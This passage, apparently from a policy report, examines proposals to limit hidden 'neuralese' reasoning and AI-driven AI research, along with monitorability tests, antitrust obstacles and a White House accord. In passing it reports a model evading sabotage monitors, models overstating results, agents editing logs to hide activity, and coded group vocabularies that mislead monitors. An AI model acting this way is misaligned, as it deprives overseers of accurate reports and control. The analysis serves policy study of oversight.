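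Companies could disclose test results too. Hubinger's critic suggested that they report how monitorable their internal models are, and that an outside organisation check the methods and see the full results. The reports could include tests that are too unreliable to use as a pass-or-fail requirement. For example, one team could secretly train a bad tendency into a model, and another could try to find it. Companies would have less reason to fight over the methods if a poor result didn't automatically stop them from using a model.

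Disclosing a poor result might not stop a company from releasing a model. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but released it anyway. Disclosure reduces the danger only if customers, investors or governments act on the information, or if companies change their plans because they expect such a response.

### Microsoft's code and its request for a law

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also bars them from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems (Scribner, 2026, *What to know about neuralese,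 the secret language only AI understands*).

A model can follow an instruction to write to other agents in English, but it can't control how many times its layers run. The part of the code about reasoning will therefore work only if Microsoft's engineers follow it when they design the models. It is in effect an architecture rule, but Microsoft enforces it on itself and can change it.

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft also asked for legislation, in a white paper and a blog post by its president, Brad Smith. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists five requests to American lawmakers, including government evaluations of the most advanced models and checks on who uses them through cloud services. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the plan, officials could halt the release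 of such models by mid-2027, and companies could not build AI to break encryption.

Microsoft's white paper *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for "legal limits on the development and use of the most dangerous AI capabilities" in its table of contents, but its executive summary calls only for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put such capabilities "off-limits". It is firmer about AI that does AI research with little human involvement, and says governments should set limits on it that tighten as the risk grows.

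Neither passage mentions hidden reasoning, and a law about capabilities might not cover it, because hidden reasoning is a way of building a model rather than something the model can do. In a later passage of the white paper, described in Baronchelli's *Neuralese in plain English* (2026), Microsoft argues that companies should have to be able to monitor advanced agents before giving them more autonomy in research and development. It quotes its own code: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it". This requirement is closer to Hubinger's outcome rule than to a ban on a design. In the headline of IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That AI Agents Are Using a Language Humans Can't Understand* (2026), Microsoft also "Wants It Banned", which goes further than these passages do.

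Microsoft gives little support for its most striking factual claim, that AI agents "are beginning to communicate with one another in language that humans don't understand" (Smith, 2026, *AI safety can't wait*). Scribner points out that Smith doesn't specify which agents do this or how common it is, and that researchers have seen it only in controlled experiments.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which Microsoft lists among its examples, doesn't supply the missing evidence. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to an investigation that Baronchelli cites. But Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is 'neuralese'?* (2026) explains that the agents did not use neuralese and that investigators could read the board. The tests by OpenAI and AISI give much better support to Smith's other claim, that models increasingly reason without showing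 their steps.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in such a law. If it follows its own code, it gives up any savings from hidden reasoning, and it loses less if its competitors have to give them up too. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but lawmakers should want better evidence than Smith's post provides.

### The case against a ban

A broad ban on hidden reasoning could prevent much larger gains than the figures for looping suggest. Scribner reports a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times as fast as agents that used text, used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens, and improved accuracy by up to 14.6%.

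If commercial systems could achieve similar savings, customers would lose a great deal from a ban, and a company would have a strong incentive to break it secretly. But the savings come from not writing the messages that a monitor would read, so the study is also a reason to set a limit soon, before companies depend on the savings.

Achiam objects that written reasoning is too fragile to rely on, and Astra's notes give that view some support. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., AISI found that parts of the notes are clipped and strangely phrased, with some words run together. It suspects that training produced this style by accident and that the model isn't trying to hide anything. A ban on looping might do nothing to prevent it. But AISI also says that monitoring "still remains highly useful", so developers would lose something valuable by giving it up now.

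Other opponents of a ban hope that interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal numbers into something people can understand, will make written reasoning unnecessary. Anthropic is building such tools, but said in December 2026 that they were "not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defense". The prospect of better tools is a good reason to adopt an outcome rule, which would let a developer with working tools use any design, but it is not a good reason to give up readable notes before the tools are ready. Hubinger's critic even sees an architecture rule as giving interpretability researchers more time.

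The hardest practical problem is defining what to ban. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the word "neuralese" in 2017 for the lists of numbers that simple agents had learned to send each other. *AI 2027* used it for a model that carries hidden states through a long task. Baronchelli says Microsoft uses it to mean reasoning or communication that is "hidden from, or unintelligible to, humans". Taken literally, Microsoft's definition would cover every language model, since even an ordinary transformer works in numbers between one token and the next. A usable rule has to limit how much hidden reasoning a model can do, which requires a measure such as Redwood's.

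Even a well-drafted limit would miss some kinds of obscurity. Baronchelli and colleagues put agents in groups of ten to play a guessing game about six indistinguishable objects. Agents built on the Qwen model named the objects with words like "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. By the end of a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different groups. The words had taken on meanings within each group that an outsider would misread.

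Redwood's measure would count those messages as readable text, because the words are ordinary English. But a monitor can work out what the words mean by comparing them with what the agents do, as Baronchelli recommends. Doing the same with thousands of unlabelled numbers is much harder, so limiting hidden states still makes sense even if readable words can mislead.

### How each rule would have treated Astra

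On a strict reading of Hubinger's rule, Astra would have failed because it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI then couldn't have used it, even internally, without better monitoring. Testers had largely told Astra to evade the monitors, but the rule calls for testing under that kind of pressure.

OpenAI would have had a case for passing the model, because monitors that saw more than Astra's notes caught all its attacks on a decoy system and all its secret work on long maths problems. The decision would have depended on which tasks counted as serious sabotage and how many misses the rule allowed. OpenAI would have been arguing about this with a product ready to sell, the situation Hubinger's critic wanted to avoid.

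Under an architecture rule, OpenAI would have known before training whether the model was allowed, but the answer depends on the rule's wording. If The Information's source is right, a ban on all looping would have ruled out Astra's design. A ban on designs that carry hidden states from token to token would probably have allowed it. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth would also have allowed it, if Pachocki's figure is accurate.

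Astra might also have been almost as hard to monitor without loops, since OpenAI denies that architecture caused the decline in monitorability. Redwood says the cause is unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. It also says that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of depth growth in ordinary models.

A disclosure rule would have let OpenAI release Astra but required it to publish a figure for the model's depth, instead of Pachocki's comparison to a model whose design is secret. Suppose that GPT-4 had 100 layers and that Astra makes 200 layer passes per token, represents each token with 16,384 numbers and handles texts of 131,072 tokens. Redwood's formula then gives a depth of 200 × (56 + 17 + 17) = 18,000, slightly more than that of any open model that reasons in text. If Astra also reused its storage so that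 each token extended the hidden chain by 100 layer passes, its depth after 1,000 tokens would be about 9 million. Nothing public suggests that Astra does this, but outsiders can't rule it out without a disclosure.

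## Using AI to build its successors

Giving up looped layers might cost a developer a tenth of its training budget. Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better ones, would be much harder to give up because it could speed up every other improvement a developer makes. That makes it the most consequential candidate for a joint ban. It is also the hardest to define, because it includes uses as minor as a programmer asking a model to find a bug.

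### An advantage that compounds

Suppose two developers each need six months to produce a new generation of models. One of them uses each model to help build the next, and each generation makes its research 20% faster than the last. Its first generation takes six months, its second five and its third a little over four. After 24 months, this developer has finished six generations while its rival has finished four, and it needs two more months for the seventh. Its lead grows for as long as the speed-up continues, whereas a saving in computing power gives a developer a fixed lead.

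AI companies call the process recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In "full" RSI, each model would build its successor without human help. If both developers in the example speed up in the same way, neither gets ahead, but both reach the sixth generation a year earlier. People who study the models' dangers then have 24 months instead of 36 to do their work.

They may also understand less of what they study. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) describes the future OpenAI and Anthropic say they are aiming for, in which AI systems do most of the research and people read the results and review reports. AI researcher David Krueger calls it "insane" to hand over the controls to a system that isn't clearly aligned, meaning one whose goals may differ from its developers' (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

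However, much of the benefit would remain if every developer used the technique. OpenAI expects automated research to make AI cheaper for everyone and to help with safety (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, 2026). Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks human safety researchers are too scarce and slow to do the work alone. A ban that also kept AI out of safety research would defeat part of its purpose.

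### How much faster research has become

In November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

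Researchers are also using agents much more. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. By August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. But an agent's day isn't equivalent to a person's. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

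None of these figures measures how much faster OpenAI's research is progressing overall. If agents did half the work ten times as fast and people did the rest at the old pace, a project would take 55% of its former time, so research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the agents did their half instantly, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that agents do worst to become the main bottleneck, and computing power may be another.

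In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Both accounts may be true, because more frequent releases don't make the index rise faster if each one improves the model less. If the accounts do conflict, the measured index is better evidence than a remark in an interview.

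Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't encountered. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better but had already encountered the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

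The best evidence of a large speed-up comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

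Epoch's test and METR's study conflict less than they seem to, because a company can speed up by testing its researchers' ideas more quickly, even if its models generate few good ideas. The difference between Anthropic and Google is harder to explain. Anthropic may use agents more effectively, or the true speed-up may be near the bottom of METR's range, where it would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

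After METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew a stronger conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all predicted that AI would probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Such a large change after one study, whose central estimate could be wrong by half, suggests that their new date could move again. Still, a ban has to anticipate the advantage developers will soon have, and measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic both show that advantage growing quickly.

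### What the proposals would forbid

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, 1,134 original signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. The letter doesn't forbid anything, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted only the ability to slow down later, not a pause.

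Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. In September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower progress now, partly because AI's growing role in building AI had made the field advance "drastically faster" since about the summer. His plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to follow (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

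Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which listed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Meanwhile, developers could continue the same research with older models, and the wording would let them use the new one for safety work. They could also sell the new model during the wait, although Amodei would separately let the government block dangerous releases and internal uses.

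Because the older model keeps working, a wait delays progress by less than its full length. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days causes a delay of

w × (1 − 1/k) days.

A 75-day wait sets a developer back 37.5 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, but only 12.5 days if it adds 20%. The rule therefore has little effect while models contribute little to research, and slows developers more as that contribution grows. Unfortunately, the gain from breaking the rule grows in the same way.

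Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is almost speechless at how short this is. Häggström optimistically assumes that only six generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, or only 42 by the formula above if each model doubled the speed of research.

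In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a more detailed model to estimate the delays. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of a model by six weeks, which Lifland estimates would gain only two or three days because other research continues. All these estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the longer wait is generous because it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

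On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

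It does suggest measuring perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next two tokens of a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but it mainly measures what pretraining achieves. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and a thousand copies of a model working together have the same perplexity as one.

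The four proposals would therefore restrict very different things:

| Proposal | What developers could not do | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing specified | All their current research |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use a much more capable model to improve later ones in its first 60 to 90 days | The same research with older models |
| Anthropic's own rule | The same, for 14 days | The same research with older models |
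| OpenAI's principles | Pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | Automate research in any way below the threshold |

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is true of the current text. If the post set a numerical limit and provided for an inspector to check compliance, it would become an outcome rule. That rule would limit how capable models become without restricting who or what builds them.

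### Different estimates and different tolerances

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had required the company to hold back models that were too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Its main reason was that if careful developers stopped and others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. In June it offered to slow down if others verifiably did the same, which follows from that argument.

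The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the February decision. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about the size of the danger.

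OpenAI's plans contain a similar tension. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement. The planned researcher would work under human supervision, so OpenAI could in principle build it and go no further. OpenAI also promises to slow or stop work it can't make safe. Pachocki said in the same week that he hoped for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026).

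Two developers can disagree about such plans because they estimate the danger differently or because they tolerate different amounts of it. Suppose one puts the chance of disaster at 1% and the other at 20%, and both would accept up to 5%. Only the first will go ahead, but convincing evidence could lead them to agree. Suppose instead that both put the chance at 5%, but one would accept up to 10% and the other only 1%. More evidence won't resolve that disagreement, so they have to bargain, or a government has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

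Most of the published dispute with Amodei is about the facts. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks this would take many years and probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful management plus moderate caution can make superintelligence acceptably safe. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, which implies a limit to the risk it will accept. But he doesn't give a figure for that limit, so outsiders can't compare it with anyone else's.

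Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause also involves what rivals would do if it stopped. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first and 60% if your rival does. You would then have reason to race a rival that is certain to race, even if you found a 50% risk appalling. If both countries went slowly, the chance would fall to 10%.

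The choice also depends on how bad losing would be. Suppose your own victory is worth 1, extinction 0 and your rival's victory v, and that going slowly leads to an outcome worth halfway between the two victories if humanity survives. Against a rival that goes slowly, going slowly is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 and rushing is worth 0.5, so going slowly is better if v is more than about 0.11. Two governments that agreed on every probability could still choose differently if one of them thought defeat was almost as bad as extinction.

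Racing is therefore poor evidence that a developer has a high tolerance for risk. How the developer responds to a binding and verifiable limit would be better evidence, since one that races only because others do should welcome such a limit. Amodei's proposals are consistent with racing for that reason. Anthropic accepts a 14-day wait when acting alone but asks for 60 to 90 days if the law binds everyone, and competition could explain the difference. But a company gives up little by supporting a law that may never pass.

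### Where assistance becomes automation

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. For years, companies have used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the far end, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. Banning everything on the spectrum would forbid programming tools that millions of people use, so any rule would have to specify which uses it prohibits.

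An agreement between developers could reserve certain work for people. OpenAI uses a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Its agents did very little of the deciding in August, so reserving that phase for people would have changed almost nothing at OpenAI then. But companies could satisfy such a rule by having someone approve whatever the agents propose. A diligent person could still follow much of the work at 3.1 hours of agent work per human hour, but at 30 hours they would have only two minutes to review each hour of it.

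A rule could instead depend on the purpose of the work. For 14 days, Anthropic won't use a new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". In April, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 had helped to optimise the chips it ran on, so that it generated text more than 20% faster. That makes it cheaper to serve customers, but also to run experiments and any training that relies on generated text. Anthropic's wording would probably permit this work, because its aim was not to improve a later model. Amodei's proposed law forbids using the model "to enhance" later ones, which might cover the same work because it makes experiments and training cheaper.

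Safety research raises a similar problem. Anthropic has used a Claude-powered agent to study weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Any better way the agent finds to supervise models may also be a better way to train them. A rule strict enough to cover this work would block useful safety research, while a looser one would let a company label much of its ordinary research as safety.

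The waiting period avoids some of these judgments by restricting particular models for a fixed time, but someone still has to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could make five successive improvements of 8% each, none of them significant on its own, and end up with a model 47% better. The rule also needs to specify when the waiting period starts, since developers can use partly trained versions of a model before training ends.

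Restricting one model can move the work to another. In August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of its hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply a total decline of only about 2%. The restriction may still have slowed OpenAI, because the other models were probably less useful. But a rule that left those models unrestricted would become less effective as they improved.

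Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. A cap would limit research by people and AI alike, so nobody would have to decide which of them had the ideas. Inspectors would still have to separate research from serving customers, but they could do that by tracking how much time chips spend on each. But a cap also slows research that people fully understand and control. That is acceptable if the main worry is the speed of progress, but rather poorly targeted if the worry is the loss of human understanding. A cap also encourages companies to choose whichever researcher, human or AI, uses less computing power.

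### What an outsider could observe

Anthropic's acceleration was hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in capability, with little change in the rate of progress before or after it. The faster trend appears only when the unreleased models are included. Outsiders can see that a company is buying more chips, but not whether AI agents or people decide what to run on them.

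Greater access reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. METR saw Anthropic's data on training, computing power and internal models, and interviewed staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that much of the evidence the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them, but rivals had to take those conclusions largely on trust.

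That trust might be enough for a waiting period. An embedded evaluator would only have to determine whether research teams used a particular model before a particular date, not estimate how much AI speeds up research. Usage records could show this if the evaluator knew about every model and could rely on the records. Piper warns that current AI systems sometimes edit their own logs to conceal their activities, so the evaluator would need copies that agents can't alter.

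Reports by the companies are less convincing. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was low, and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support it. The case relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Better tests may not solve the problem for long, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

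OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). Common measures would make the companies easier to compare, since OpenAI now reports success on tasks while Google tracks a capability index. But a faster rise in capability doesn't show what caused it. Gemini 4 Argon scored above Google's trend, which Google attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment. If a ban on automated research had been in force, an outsider with only the score could not have told whether that explanation was true or Google had broken the ban.

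## Agreements between companies and limits set by national law

Even if AI developers could check on each other, competition law might stop them from agreeing to give up a technique. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering why the companies made them. The clearest examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output. Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause in AI development the same way.

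A ban on one technique is narrower than a pause, but if the technique makes models cheaper, the ban still denies customers a benefit of competition. Authorities have acted against agreements to hold back technology before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. EU law expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development".

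Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI developers would be holding back one that might endanger it. This difference may not help them in an American court. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering work would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward an AI agreement, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court. Companies that lose such cases pay three times the damage, and customers and state governments can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

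The earlier two-company example shows how strong this deterrent can be. If each company that uses the technique adds a 0.5% chance of disaster, a ban saves the two companies a total of $16 million. It also costs their customers $36 million in lost savings, so a successful lawsuit could cost the companies $108 million. They would do better not to sign if they thought their chance of losing in court was above about 15%. Yet if the disaster would also cost outsiders $8 billion, the ban would leave society about $60 million better off.

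### From separate decisions to a binding pact

A company that gives up a technique on its own runs little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. The risk rises when a company offers to hold back if its rivals do too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with using a public call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down is similar in form, though safety is a much more sympathetic motive than higher prices.

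Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit in September 2026 accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement, since American courts don't infer one merely because competitors act alike. Several of the companies' leaders had called for slower progress that month, but similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement.

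A shared standard carries more antitrust risk than separate decisions. Suppose an industry body recommends, without requiring it, that models run their layers no more than four times. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to such standards, but they also look at who wrote them and how. In 1980, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's annual meeting with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The steel companies said plastic was a fire hazard, but in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust law. AI developers that voted to ban a technique used mainly by a smaller rival would invite the same suspicion.

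A binding pact is riskier still, because the clear commitments, inspections and penalties it needs to prevent cheating also make it easier to attack in court. Felstead points out that they establish both that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

Companies can avoid this problem by asking for a law. Obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. Developers may therefore jointly ask Congress to ban a technique that they might not be allowed to ban among themselves.

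### Requests for an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration has called this request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking such exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

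Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, ABC News reports. That is true of inviting outside evaluators, which each company can do alone, but it may not be true of a joint ban, which requires an agreement between companies.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI deserve special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said the government should regulate AI directly, because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber quotes only seven answers, without names, so they aren't a survey of the profession.

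The Justice Department could give guidance in a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department and the FTC have also opened a public inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A favourable letter would reduce the legal risk of a shared standard, but it wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing over a binding pact. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The argument is more convincing for sharing test results than for agreeing to withhold an improvement.

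### Pausing when a model fails a test

Felstead considers *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) the most developed plan for a joint pause. The plan starts with tests of each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as developing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, keeps it off the market and pauses work on similar models. The other developers learn of the failure from that developer, a public announcement or an auditor that works for all of them. They pause work on their own similar models, restrict access to any they have already released, and stop publishing related research. During the pause, the first developer isolates the failed model, investigates the cause of the failure and tries to make it safer. Developers resume only when they meet set safety thresholds.

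Under the scheme's four versions, developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, sign up with a common auditor, or obey a law. Felstead considers the auditor version easier to defend in court than a direct agreement, because each company signs a contract only with the auditor. But one company's failed test would still restrict what another could sell.

All four versions depend on what counts as a similar model. Alaga and Schuett suggest architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria, but leave the exact measure to later research. Similarity is easier to define when the scheme applies to a technique. If a looped model failed a test of monitorability, developers could pause all designs above a certain opaque serial depth and continue with shallower ones. That would disrupt their work much less than pausing over a dangerous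 capability, which might affect every large model they were training.

However, justifying a pause over a technique takes more evidence than justifying one over a capability. A model that can design a biological weapon is dangerous whatever gave it that ability, but a model may be hard to monitor because of better pretraining rather than the technique in question. If Astra had triggered a pause, investigators would first have had to establish whether looping made it hard to monitor.

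The burden would also fall unevenly. If only one developer uses a technique, it could lose its lead by failing a test, while its rivals would be unaffected, so it has a reason not to test very hard. An auditor shared by all developers would reduce that problem. If the auditor knew every developer's design, it could also notify only those that used the technique, without revealing it to the rest.

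Because any single failure stops everyone, each additional test raises the chance of an unnecessary pause. If six developers each run four rounds of tests a year, and a safe model has a 2% chance of failing each round, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause is about 38%. A second, independent test to confirm each failure would reduce that to about 1%. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold so that pauses remain rare, but they recognise that a threshold set too high would miss dangerous models.

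### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to four things. The company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team must make sure the monitoring works and fix any problems. An outside auditor must check the monitoring independently, and a committee of the board must oversee the whole process.

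None of these commitments mentions a technique. They could affect hidden reasoning indirectly, because a company that monitors its models by reading their chains of thought might have to explain to the auditor why that monitoring had stopped working. The board committee would then have to make sure the company dealt with the problem. But the company could choose how, and the accord doesn't define how much monitoring is enough.

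Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no way to enforce it. American media cited in 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) note that the text lists no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) adds that companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. On the day of the signing, Trump also said the government wouldn't limit AI development.

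The accord has had some follow-up. In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether it has given up a technique.

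The signatories will also meet regularly to work on standards, according to 央广网. They could use those meetings to discuss a limit on hidden reasoning, but the president's support wouldn't necessarily make such a limit lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had tacitly approved it.

### Three proposals in Congress

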